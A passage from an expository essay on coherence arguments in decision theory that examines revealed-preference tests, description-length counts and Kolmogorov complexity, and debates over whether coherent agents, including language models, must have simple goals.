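| Mean shortfall from a perfect Afriat index, pairs | 2.6% |

About 80% of the households failed, but usually in few places and by small amounts. For a household with the average monthly food bill of $213, an index of 6% comes to about $12.80. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had larger violations.

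Some of these violations may come from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but about one transaction in seven took place at another price, mainly because of coupons. They tested whether errors as large as the typical coupon discount could explain the violations, and at the usual 5% level they could not rule out this explanation for any of them. They could rule it out for about 5% of the violations only after shrinking the assumed errors to a fifth of that size. They acknowledge that the test is biased towards finding households consistent. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. Their result shows that the evidence against these households is weak, but not that the households were consistent.

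A household's tastes can also change. Someone who wants ice cream in July and soup in January may look inconsistent in the purchase record while choosing sensibly in both months. If this explained the violations, comparing summer with winter should produce larger ones than comparing winter with spring, when people buy less ice cream in both seasons. But the average index was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring. Echenique and colleagues suggest that prices may have moved in a way that hid seasonal tastes.

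A third possibility is that the tester left something out. The study looks only at food, which requires assuming that a household's other purchases affect its food choices only through the money left over. A family that buys a freezer may have a good reason to start choosing different groceries, but the freezer won't appear on its food receipts.

### When almost anyone would pass

A test can also be too weak for anyone to fail. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income changes, she can afford everything in the richer week that she could afford in the poorer one. As long as she spends her whole budget each week, nothing she buys can violate GARP. She can fail only if the budgets cross, meaning that each week she can afford something she couldn't afford in the other.

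Researchers often compare real shoppers with simulated ones who choose at random. Echenique and colleagues simulated such shoppers by randomly dividing each household's actual spending among the goods. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones, so the real households looked much less consistent than the random ones.

The likely reason is that the simulation randomised spending on each good instead of the quantity bought. Someone who spends a random share of her money on coffee tends to buy less of it when the price goes up, as a sensible shopper would. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor model of irrationality. But the simulation shows that a household could have passed this test without any preferences about food. In *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues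 respond to this problem by assuming that the consumer behaves randomly, and crediting her with approximate utility maximisation only if the data give enough evidence against random behaviour.

An experimenter can also choose budgets that make the test harder. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) with a panel of Dutch households, 1,182 of them according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the study. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. A computer drew each budget line at random, so the exchange rate between blue and red tokens changed from round to round. Each line allowed at least 50 tokens in one of the accounts and at most 100 in either.

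Choi and colleagues found that participants with higher incomes and more education made more consistent choices, as did younger people and men. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The association barely changed when they controlled for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality test results. This fits the idea that inconsistent choices cost money, but the study didn't test whether making people more consistent would make them richer.

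Somebody who always kept the two accounts equal would get a perfect score, and so would somebody who always put every token in the account where tokens were cheaper.

### Whether one set of beliefs could justify every decision

Purchase records are less useful for judging an investment manager, because her choices depend on what she expects to happen. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) ask when a set of such decisions can be justified together. They take as given the possible states of the world and the utility of each asset in each state. The manager states the guaranteed amount she considers equal in value to each asset, and they check whether any beliefs could explain all her answers.

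Suppose first that she has to name a single probability for each state. She can do so unless a sceptic finds a combination of assets, held or owed in any amounts, that pays less in every state than her valuations imply. Take two states and three assets:

| Asset | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Her valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

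She values one unit of D the same as half a unit each of B and F. But D pays 0.4 in either state and the other two together pay 0.5, so the sceptic wins. Her valuation of B implies that state 1 has probability 0.4, while her valuation of F implies 0.6.

She might reply that nobody knows these probabilities, and that she values each asset by its worst average over a range of them. If the probability of state 1 can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, she values all three assets at 0.4. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that some set of probabilities will justify her valuations in this way unless the sceptic can win with a combination in which he owes at most one asset. His winning combination owed two, B and F, so it no longer counts against her.

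The looser standard still rules out some valuations. Suppose one asset pays 0 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and she values it at −0.6. Another pays 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, and she values it at −0.5. Both do worse in state 2, so a cautious manager should value both using the highest probability of state 2 in her range. Her first valuation implies that this probability is 0.6 and her second implies that it is 0.5, so no range fits both.

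Checking her valuations in pairs is enough when there are only two states. With three or more, every pair may be justifiable even though the whole set isn't, so a tester who questions one decision at a time can miss the problem.

A manager who passes may still have absurd beliefs. Gilboa and Samuelson point out that some beliefs would justify investing in a pre-emptive strike on Mars. They suggest ruling out such beliefs by requiring her to accept additional valuations. They also assume that her utilities are known. This is a strong assumption, because a manager with unusual aims could defend many more decisions if she could choose her utilities too.

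### Asking language models to choose

Researchers have applied similar tests to language models, using answers instead of purchases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each model chose each outcome. Then they fitted a utility with some random variation to every outcome and checked how well these utilities predicted the model's choices.

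The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% you would expect from coin tosses. This is a real regularity, but 500 outcomes contain over 20 million triples, so a rate just under 1% would still leave about 200,000 cycles. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. The fitted utilities implied some striking exchange rates. GPT-4o, for example, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A test of coherence can't rule out such a rate, just as it can't rule out Robert's.

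Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, and they treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. But the answers can't establish completeness, because the models had to choose "A" or "B" even if they had a preferential gap, and nobody ran the bonus test to look for one. The answers also had no consequences for the models. When the models answered open questions freely, the largest ones named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities predict behaviour outside the questionnaire only roughly. All the models date from before February 2025, and the trend may not hold for newer ones.

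*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that models become more "incoherent" the longer they reason, where incoherence means the share of a model's errors that comes from random variation between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0 in this sense, and so would a pizza customer who always made the same cyclic choices between toppings. Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated answers before looking for cycles, which removes much of this variation, so the same model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

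## Why passing every test does not make the utility function simple

An agent that passes every test has preferences with no cycles or gaps, takes risks consistently, and could not get more of everything by rearranging its spending. Some utility function therefore fits its choices. This limits how complicated its preferences can be, and you can count by how much.

### Counting the orders

Suppose the agent strictly prefers one dish in each pair drawn from ten dishes. There are 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible patterns of answers. A pattern contains no cycle only if it comes from ranking the dishes from best to worst. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such rankings, so about one pattern in ten million passes.

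Recording an arbitrary pattern takes 45 bits, one for each pair. Recording an order takes only about 21.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3,628,800.

| Options | Bits for any pattern of choices | Bits for a consistent order | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 10 | 45 | 21.8 | 48% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 | 1.7% |

Coherence therefore does make an agent simpler in the sense that it shrinks the table of choices, by more than 98% with 1,000 options. But the number of bits left still grows faster than the number of options. The simplicity of a utility function is measured against a full list of its values, and for an agent that only ranks its options, the remaining 8,530 bits are that list. Coherence lets you replace the table of choices with this list, but it doesn't make the list shorter.

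Allowing ties changes the numbers but not this conclusion. Ten dishes then have 102,247,563 possible rankings (26.6 bits) out of 3⁴⁵ patterns of answers (71.3 bits).

Coherence constrains preferences even more when the options include lotteries. An agent could face infinitely many choices among lotteries over 100 dishes, but if it satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, 98 numbers determine its preferences in all of them. With the worst dish set at 0 and the best at 1, these numbers are the utilities of the other 98 dishes. The axioms allow each one to be anything from 0 to 1. Specifying each to the nearest thousandth takes about 10 bits, so the full list takes nearly 1,000 bits.

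### Short descriptions are scarce

The alphabetical order of 100 dishes has a short description, and so does the order by price if you have the menu. To see how many orders have short descriptions, we can start with ten dishes. If we label them 0 to 9 and list their orders as in a dictionary, from 0123456789 to 9876543210, we can specify any order by its place in the list. This takes at most 22 bits, plus a fixed instruction for turning places into orders.

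Two orders can't share a description, and few descriptions are short. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so only 2ᵏ − 1 strings, counting the empty one, are shorter than k bits. Buhrman, Jiang and colleagues, in *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, use this count to prove that in any set of m objects, at least m(1 − 2⁻ᶜ) + 1 have no description shorter than log₂ m − c bits, with log₂ m rounded down. So if there are m possible orders, fewer than one in 2ᶜ has a description more than c bits shorter than the rounded log₂ m, which is about the number of bits needed to give an order's position in a full list.

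For 100 dishes, log₂ m rounds down to 524. With c = 20, fewer than one order in a million has a description shorter than 504 bits. Fewer than one in 10⁷⁸ has a description shorter than half the full length.

The lemma still holds if the description can refer to a fixed body of information. If you already have every dish's price, recipe and calorie count, "fewest calories first" is a short description of an order that might otherwise have looked arbitrary. But other orders still lack a short description, and the share of orders that have one stays below the same limit.

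You can't always tell whether an order is complicated by looking at it. The order 2783915460 seems to have no pattern, yet it can be described briefly as the millionth in the dictionary list. No program can work out the length of the shortest description in every case. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, you could use it to write a second program that searches through all strings until it finds one with no description shorter than a billion bits, then prints it. But the second program would itself be a description of that string, and far shorter than a billion bits.

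A tester can therefore show that an agent's utility function is simple by producing a short description of it, but has no general method for showing that no such description exists. The count covers the whole set of preference orders. The agents we meet aren't drawn at random from that set, so the count doesn't show that their preferences are usually complicated. If their preferences are simple, though, something besides coherence must have made them so.

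### Renaming the dishes

You can also see this by changing the names. Suppose an agent ranks 100 dishes alphabetically and passes every test. If we then shuffle the names in the record of its preferences, replacing every "curry" with "soup", every "soup" with "trifle", and so on, the new record describes an agent with different tastes that also passes every test.

The axioms apply to all options alike. If the new preferences contained a cycle, a gap, or a violation of Independence or Continuity, the old ones would have contained the same flaw under the old names. The new utility function gives soup the utility that curry had, and likewise for every other dish. It gives the right expected utility for every lottery because the renaming leaves the probabilities unchanged.

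You can turn any strict order of the 100 dishes into any other by renaming the dishes, so if one satisfies the axioms, they all do. There are too many orders for all of them to be simple, so satisfying the axioms does not make an order simple.

However, renaming can change the length of the description. "Alphabetical" is enough to describe the first agent, but describing the second in the same way also requires giving the renaming, which can take about 525 bits. The argument applies beyond the four axioms, to any set of conditions that treats all outcomes alike and allows at least one strict order. Such a set must allow every strict order, so it can't guarantee simplicity. This includes money pumps and any future coherence theorem of the same sort.

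Yudkowsky wouldn't object to any of this. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he says he has not shown by pure logic that an ideal agent must find pineapple tastier than mushroom.

### Which language to measure in

Changing the language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, as Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s. Bédard illustrates their theorem with the programming languages LISP and Python. A LISP program that prints an order becomes a Python program if you put a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of it, and the same works in reverse.

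*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can still be arbitrarily large in practice, which matters most for short strings. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

If he was right, it means little to call one order of ten dishes simpler than another without naming a language, since any of them can be specified in only 22 bits. An arbitrary order of 100 dishes takes 525 bits, about as much as two languages might disagree by. An arbitrary order of 1,000 dishes takes 8,530 bits, so a 300-bit description of one would be short in any reasonable language.

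A tester can also cheat by choosing the language after seeing the agent. The tester can let the single bit 1 stand for any order, then put a 0 in front of every program in the old language so that the new one can still describe everything else. That order now has a one-bit description, and every other description is just one bit longer than before. A tester should therefore choose the language, like the list of outcomes, before looking at the choices.

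Every language has the same number of strings shorter than k bits, and each string describes at most one order. The limit of one in 2ᶜ is therefore the same in every language, although changing the language can change which orders have short descriptions.

### When more is better

Tests of spending do treat some outcomes differently, because the tester names goods that the agent wants more of. If you swap the names "three apples" and "one apple", the agent may fail because it would then prefer fewer apples.

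Naming goods in this way rules out most preference orders. Suppose a basket can hold one, two or three apples and one, two or three oranges. The nine possible baskets have 362,880 strict orders, but only 42 of these always rank the basket with more fruit higher when two baskets differ in only one kind of fruit. With up to ten of each fruit there are 100 baskets, and assuming "more is better" reduces the information needed to specify an order from about 525 bits to about 209. This simplification comes from what the tester knows about the agent's wants, since an agent that preferred fewer apples could be just as coherent.

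The exchange rates are still free, for much the same reason that the order of the dishes was. Suppose an agent values an orange at 2 apples, and fruit comes in any fraction. We can rename every basket so that each new orange stands for 3.5 old ones, without changing the apples. More oranges are still better, and an agent that wasted nothing before still wastes nothing, but it now values an orange at 7 apples. Renaming this way can produce any positive exchange rate, so "more is better" can't favour one rate over another.

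You can measure the rates in any unit, such as the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds, which Yudkowsky suggests. A hospital with a hundred categories of patient would have ninety-nine rates, which would take about 1,000 bits to write down at 10 bits each.

### Twenty features of a flat

Exchange rates are a compact way to describe what someone wants if the values of different things can be added together. Suppose someone choosing a flat cares about 20 features, such as whether it has a balcony, whether it has a lift, and whether it is upstairs. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible flats. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, 20 numbers determine the value of every flat. If the features can affect each other's value, you may need many more.

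| How the features combine | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Each counts separately | 20 |
| Pairs can also affect each other | 210 |
| Pairs and trios can affect each other | 1,350 |
| Every combination can have its own value | 1,048,576 |

An agent of any of these types can be coherent. At 10 bits per number, an agent of the first type takes 200 bits to describe, while an arbitrary ranking of all the flats takes about 19.5 million bits.

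A utility function of the first type is simple compared with a full list of its values, even if the 20 numbers follow no pattern. So you can infer this simplicity if you know that someone's values add up, but coherence doesn't guarantee that they do.

Knowing that every feature is an improvement doesn't help much. There are 184,756 flats with exactly ten of the features, and none of them has all the features of another plus an extra one. "More is better" therefore doesn't rank any of these flats against each other, and specifying an arbitrary order for them alone takes about 3 million bits.

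### Why the values need not add up

Economists call values that add up in this way additively separable. The book chapter *Separability* describes separability in general as an assumption that the evaluation of a part affects the utility of the whole independently of the other parts. It presents this as a way to simplify choices by leaving some considerations aside.

Someone who uses a wheelchair has a good reason not to value a flat this way. A lift makes an enormous difference to her if the flat is upstairs and hardly any if it is on the ground floor. A coin toss can reveal this. Suppose she can have either of these gambles, with the other 18 features the same throughout:

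| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Upstairs with a lift | Ground floor without a lift |
| Second gamble | Upstairs without a lift | Ground floor with a lift |

Both gambles give her an even chance of living upstairs and an even chance of a lift. If the two values added up, the gambles would have the same expected utility and she would be indifferent. But she prefers the first, because the second might leave her unable to reach her front door. This preference is consistent with all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An expected-utility maximiser's utility function is additive if it is indifferent in every such case, whichever two features vary and however the others are fixed.

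The Independence axiom doesn't require you to value the features of a single outcome separately. It lets you evaluate the flat you would get on heads separately from the flat you would get on tails, because you will only ever live in one of them. But the lift and the stairs are in the same building, so the value you place on one can depend on the other.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which an agent's preferences among outcomes that involve no risk fit an additive utility function, one that sums a separate value for each good. His theorem concerns goods that can vary continuously, at least three of which matter to the agent. The preferences must be continuous, and for every group of goods, the agent's ranking of different amounts of them must not depend on how much it has of the others. With 20 goods there are over a million groups, but W. M. Gorman showed in 1968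 that you don't have to check them all. Under similar conditions, if two overlapping groups pass this test, so do the two groups combined, the goods they share, and the goods that only one of them includes. You can therefore check 19 pairs that overlap in a chain, such as the first and second goods, the second and third, and so on.

With only two goods, even that condition isn't enough. Suppose a shopper is choosing among the nine baskets of apples and oranges, always wants more of either fruit, and also has these preferences:

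- 1 apple and 2 oranges over 2 apples and 1 orange
- 2 apples and 3 oranges over 3 apples and 2 oranges
- 3 apples and 1 orange over 1 apple and 3 oranges

If a basket's value were the value of its apples plus the value of its oranges, you could add the first two preferences and cancel the 2 apples and 2 oranges that appear on both sides. Then 1 apple and 3 oranges would be worth more than 3 apples and 1 orange, which contradicts the third preference. Yet her preferences fit a complete order of the nine baskets, so no trader can lead her through a series of trades she prefers and back to the basket she started with. Of the 42 orders in which more is better, 36 fit a sum, and the other six fail in this way or in the same way with apples and oranges swapped.

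For two goods, the theorems therefore also need the Thomsen condition, which rules out a similar pattern with indifference in place of preference. In work on additive utility, Gonzales gives an example where the goods are independent but this condition fails. He also points out that the standard theorems assume solvability, which means roughly that you can always exactly offset a change in one good by adjusting another. You can't do that with a lift, which is either there or not, so these theorems don't cover the 20 features of a flat. The coin-toss test does cover them, because you can adjust the probabilities as finely as you like.

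### Whether a long utility function is any use

In an old exchange on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that utility functions are supposed to be simple, and that if someone's preferences aren't simple, there is no point in calling them a utility function rather than a set of preferences. Another participant answered that utility functions are supposed to be coherent but may be complex.

*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* gives a more careful version of the objection. It accepts that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences, but argues that infinitely many other models could too, so the choice should depend on which is most useful and least likely to mislead. It objects less to using utility functions to design an AI, because designers want an AI to be predictable and to have stable preferences.

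The objection is right about some utility functions. As one participant in the exchange pointed out, a utility-based model of an agent need never be much longer than the shortest model of its actions, because Shah's recipe for fitting a utility function to any behaviour adds only a fixed instruction to that shortest model. But you need the model before you can write the function, so the function can't predict anything the model doesn't. The recipe also gives the robot that always twitches a very simple utility function, though few people would say it has a simple goal.

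The agent that ranks 100 dishes in an arbitrary order is a better case for long utility functions. Its function takes 525 bits, but the table of its choices takes 4,950, and you can use the difference to make predictions. You can learn the order by adding dishes to a ranked list one at a time. The agent compares each new dish with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until its place is found. After at most 573 questions, you can predict the agent's answers to at least 4,377 more. If the agent had tossed a coin for each pair, the first 573 answers would not help you predict the others.

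Someone in the exchange also defended utility functions as a way to compare agents. Suppose you and I have each ranked the dishes. On average, two random orders disagree on 2,475 of the 4,950 pairs. If ours disagree on only 300, we have similar tastes, even if neither of us could describe them briefly. Someone who already had your order could describe mine in at most about 320 bits by listing the changes.

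A long utility function doesn't prevent trade, either. If Alice values an orange at 2 apples and her neighbour values one at 4, Alice can sell him an orange for 3 apples, and both gain by their own standards. They need to know only how each of them values one more orange, however complicated the rest of their preferences are.

Short utility functions can also mislead. The original objector pointed out that people who study the stock market treat investors as maximising expected profit, although most investors wouldn't commit murder for money. This function works because the market offers a narrow range of choices. Anyone who assumed it captured all of an investor's preferences would make terrible predictions outside the market.

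Yudkowsky defends coherence arguments but is impatient with people who expect goals to be simple. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he complains about meeting people who think they have found an "amazingly simple utility function" that would make a superintelligence turn out well.

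## What further premises would be needed to infer simple goals

Coherence alone doesn't make a utility function simple, but it might when combined with some other fact about the agent. The most mathematically developed proposal starts from the fact that a real agent has limited time to think.

### Too many combinations to check

Suppose you have 30 decisions to make, with two options each. You can list the options in 60 lines, but they combine in over a billion ways. If the values of your choices add up, you can pick the better option each time and finish after 30 comparisons. If the value of one choice depends on the others, you may have to compare many combinations.

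Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, turns this into a theorem with five conditions.

- The agent always maximises expected utility exactly, for some continuous utility function.
- It can choose between any two lotteries, and from any menu like the one above, where it makes several decisions and can combine the options freely.
- Its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description.
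- Its preferences are symmetric, as when an investor doesn't mind which asset a dollar comes from.
- P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have no quick general solution even though you can quickly check an answer to them. Nobody has proved this, but 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it.

The agent's utility function must then be a sum, u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ), with one term for each decision. This is a strong restriction. For example, an investor who cares only about her total income can satisfy it only if she values every extra dollar equally, which makes her risk-neutral.

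The proof shows that an agent with any other symmetric utility function could quickly solve puzzles that seem to have no quick solution. One such puzzle involves a host deciding which dishes to serve. Each guest makes a request with two parts, such as "serve fish or leave out the peanuts", and is happy if the host does either. Pleasing as many guests as possible is a problem called MAX 2-SAT, which has no quick general solution if P ≠ NP.

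Now suppose we draw one guest at random, and each of the host's decisions earns a point if it satisfies part of that guest's request. The host's utility is the score of her best decision, so a second point adds nothing. Her expected utility is then the share of guests who are happy. If she could always maximise it quickly, she could also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly. Camara builds a similar puzzle for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum.

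Without symmetry, some decisions can affect each other's value. You might want snow boots if you live in Chicago and petrol if you live in Los Angeles, but once you've chosen a city you can consider the two purchases separately. Camara calls the general condition Hadwiger separability. It can be described using a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between two dots if the value of one decision depends on the other. You can delete dots, or merge dots that are joined, until every remaining dot is joined to all the others. The condition requires that the largest number of dots you can finish with grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. This version of the theorem needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

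The premise therefore supports a kind of simplicity, because values that split into parts take far fewer numbers to specify than a separate value for every combination. But each part can still be arbitrary, like the hospital administrator's exchange rates. An agent choosing one dish from a hundred can rank the dishes in any order, because a single choice involves no combinations.

You also can't use the theorem to draw conclusions from a particular purchase, because it concerns how computing time grows over all possible menus, and a program could store the best choice from any single menu. Camara also cites a result by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman that if a finite record of purchases by a shopper with a budget fits any utility function, it fits one that is quick to maximise.

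Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* that it doesn't matter that people aren't computers, as long as people also can't quickly solve the hardest puzzles. If someone could, we could use their choices to solve important problems in science and industry.

### When giving up an axiom pays

An agent whose values don't split into separate parts can also save time by no longer maximising expected utility exactly. Camara proves that this can leave it better off by its own standards.

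Suppose someone faces 98 decisions and then rolls a hundred-sided die. In the first decision, option A pays $1 if the die lands on 1, in the second if it lands on 2, and so on. In every decision, option B pays $1 if the die lands on 99 or 100. She wants to maximise the average of the square root of her total winnings, so the first dollar matters much more to her than the fiftieth.

| How she chooses | What she may win | Average square root |
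|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2% chance of $98 | 0.198 |
| A every time | 98% chance of $1 | 0.98 |
| B once, then A every time | 99% chance of $1 | 0.99 |

An agent that likes money and whose utility adds up across decisions takes B every time, because each B is twice as likely to pay as the corresponding A. It gets only a fifth of what it could have had. With 9,998 decisions and a die sized to match, it would get about a fiftieth.

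The last row comes from a greedy rule. She makes the first decision as if the others would pay nothing, then makes each later decision in light of the ones before it. B is the better first choice, but after that A adds more. Camara proves that this rule always achieves at least half the best possible average if winning more is never worse and extra winnings matter less and less. Under a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, no quick method that maximises expected utility for some continuous utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of that best average as the number of decisions grows.

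The greedy rule violates Continuity because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. A better method is to compute both the greedy choice and the consistent agent's choice, and take whichever scores higher. This method never does worse than the consistent agent and sometimes does better, but its choices from different menus may not fit any single ranking.

These proofs concern the hardest menus, which an agent may rarely meet. Camara accepts that it would be sensible to use a method that finds the best choice within a minute 99% of the time and settles for something worse otherwise. But an agent that does this isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. If hard menus are rare, that is a reason to doubt the premise that agents maximise expected utility exactly, and without that premise you can't infer that their values are separable.

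The mathematical result is well supported, though it depends on the conjectures and the paper still awaits a journal's final approval (Camara lists it as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*). But an agent short of time can either have separable values or give up exact maximisation, and the theorem doesn't establish which the agent will do.

### Simple goals and simple habits

Another possible premise is that short explanations of behaviour are more likely to be true than long ones. By itself this doesn't favour simple goals, because an explanation that cites a simple habit is also short.

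Suppose a driver turns left at the mill every morning and ends up at the bakery. Either a habit of turning left there or a goal of reaching the bakery would explain this. If the council closes the road on the left, she will drive up to the barrier if she has only the habit, but look for another route if she has the goal.

Demski argues that utility theory rules out no behaviour by itself, but that assuming an agent's beliefs and goals are simple leads to different predictions from assuming its policy is simple. He thinks the claim worth debating is that highly capable agents usually behave in ways you can explain with a simple utility function. He says the argument for this claim certainly isn't the usual coherence arguments. It may or may not be possible to build a simplicity assumption into them.

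His evidence comes from how we explain people's behavior. He expects a simple account of someone's goals and beliefs to predict her behavior better than a list of her habits when she is in an unusual situation and has time to think. We probably wouldn't talk about goals so much if knowing people's habits were enough. But he thinks simple policies often describe realistic agents better, and he would use both kinds of explanation.

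Ngo replies that this supports the everyday idea of a goal at least as much as it supports utility functions. For example, many people try never to lie, which is easy to state as a rule about actions but becomes a complicated goal in utility theory. Demski agrees that it's better to treat such a rule as a policy. So the premise helps only where a goal gives the shorter explanation, which has to be checked for each agent.

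### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns that check into a calculation. It calls a system a device when the system is described by how it responds to inputs, and an agent when it is described by what it is trying to achieve. If the two are considered equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent, given its observed behaviour, is G/(D + G), where D is the average probability of that behaviour under the device descriptions and G is the average under the agent descriptions.

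The experiment used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and could make mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
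| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In an analysis by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device at first. It looked like an agent once the analysis allowed for agents that occasionally change goals. The shortest good explanation of a system may therefore involve several goals.

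The method works on this grid because Orseau and colleagues supplied a list of four simple goals. An agent pursuing a complicated goal that wasn't on the list might have looked like a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

The two kinds of description become harder to tell apart if you consider every possible program. You can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. This program has a fixed length, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, which weakens this equivalence.

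Ronny Fernandez proposes a similar test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising expected utility. The twitching robot fails this test because "it twitches again" predicts its behaviour as well as a model of the whole world plus a utility function that favours twitching, and is much shorter.

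He also offers a looser version, in which you ask which model is most useful to you. Shah objects that many people find it easiest to think of their laptops as pursuing goals, but shouldn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the looser version, because which model is most useful to you depends on how much you know about laptops. The version about program length depends only on the programming language, but no method can always find the shortest program.

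### Preferences or mistakes

These tests assume that you know roughly how well the agent pursues its goals. If you have to work out its goals and its mistakes together, you can't separate them by preferring short explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases.

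Suppose Anna eats ice cream every evening. You can explain this in several ways.

- She gets a reward for whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- She gets a penalty for whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- She has no preferences at all, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

None of these three explanations is much longer than the shortest possible one. A short program can work out Anna's behaviour from any explanation that predicts it, then turn that behaviour into any of the three. So if the shortest explanation takes a million bits, each of these takes a million plus a small constant, in any reasonable programming language.

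A sensible explanation of Anna's behavior is that she loves her children and mostly acts on that love. Reversing both parts gives the explanation that she hates them and mostly acts against her own wishes. The two explanations are almost equally long, and watching her for longer wouldn't help us choose between them, because they predict the same behavior in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account we'd accept is longer than these strange ones. It has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, without proof. They suggest that people agree about each other's wishes and mistakes because they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

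Assuming that the agent is coherent removes only some of this ambiguity. It rules out the Anna who always takes the lowest reward, but not the other two strange explanations, because neither involves a mistake. An Anna who wants to do exactly what she does always gets what she wants, and an Anna with no preferences can't choose badly. To rule these out, you need a further assumption about what people like Anna want. If you assume that their goals are simple, you can't then claim to have discovered that they are.

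### Pressure to become coherent

Grace thinks the process that makes an agent coherent favours some wants over others, even if coherent agents can want anything. An incoherent agent may have reason to reform itself, its makers may have reason to reform it, and it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

She replies to Shah's example of a twitching robot that looking coherent isn't enough. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by switching to one that covers only evenings. Some utility function fits this sequence of choices. But if the program only wants you to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

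She compares this with two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy sitting there. The couple in the second want to go to different places, and neither will let the other choose. Neither car is moving, but you'd expect the second to drive off eventually.

Grace guesses that an agent reformed in this way will stay close to where it started. If it is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls or 15, it will probably settle on something like 12, and is very unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will pursue its goals more forcefully. She concludes that pressure towards coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely, though she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It can't be very strong in humans, who still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions.

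Shah largely agrees. He thinks the argument works if an agent already cares about things and you expect those things to be fairly simple. He and Grace end up agreeing that coherence might turn an agent with weak goals into one with strong goals, but that it doesn't explain how the agent came to have goals at all.

Ngo's more fundamental objection is that Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the agent, as distinct from its behaviour, but she describes those preferences in terms of what the agent tends to do. He compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. You could prove theorems about health points, and real people have something like health, but you wouldn't design an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible. Another commenter replies that a theorem giving every patient a number of health points would greatly help in deciding whom to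 treat first. Ngo agrees, but says that using the number to design a liver would still go badly.

I think Grace's argument survives this objection in cases like the gym membership, where you can look at how a program weighs price against quality. For a system whose workings nobody understands, Ngo is right that we don't yet know what the argument is about.

Reform doesn't lead to simple goals in either case. The agent with the red balls has replaced a vague exchange rate with a precise one, and an agent with a hundred vague rates would end up with a hundred precise ones. Reform can even make an agent more complicated. One reader pointed out that an agent might just add an easy fix for the particular money pump it has met, which would make the agent's description longer.

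### Making the world easy to describe

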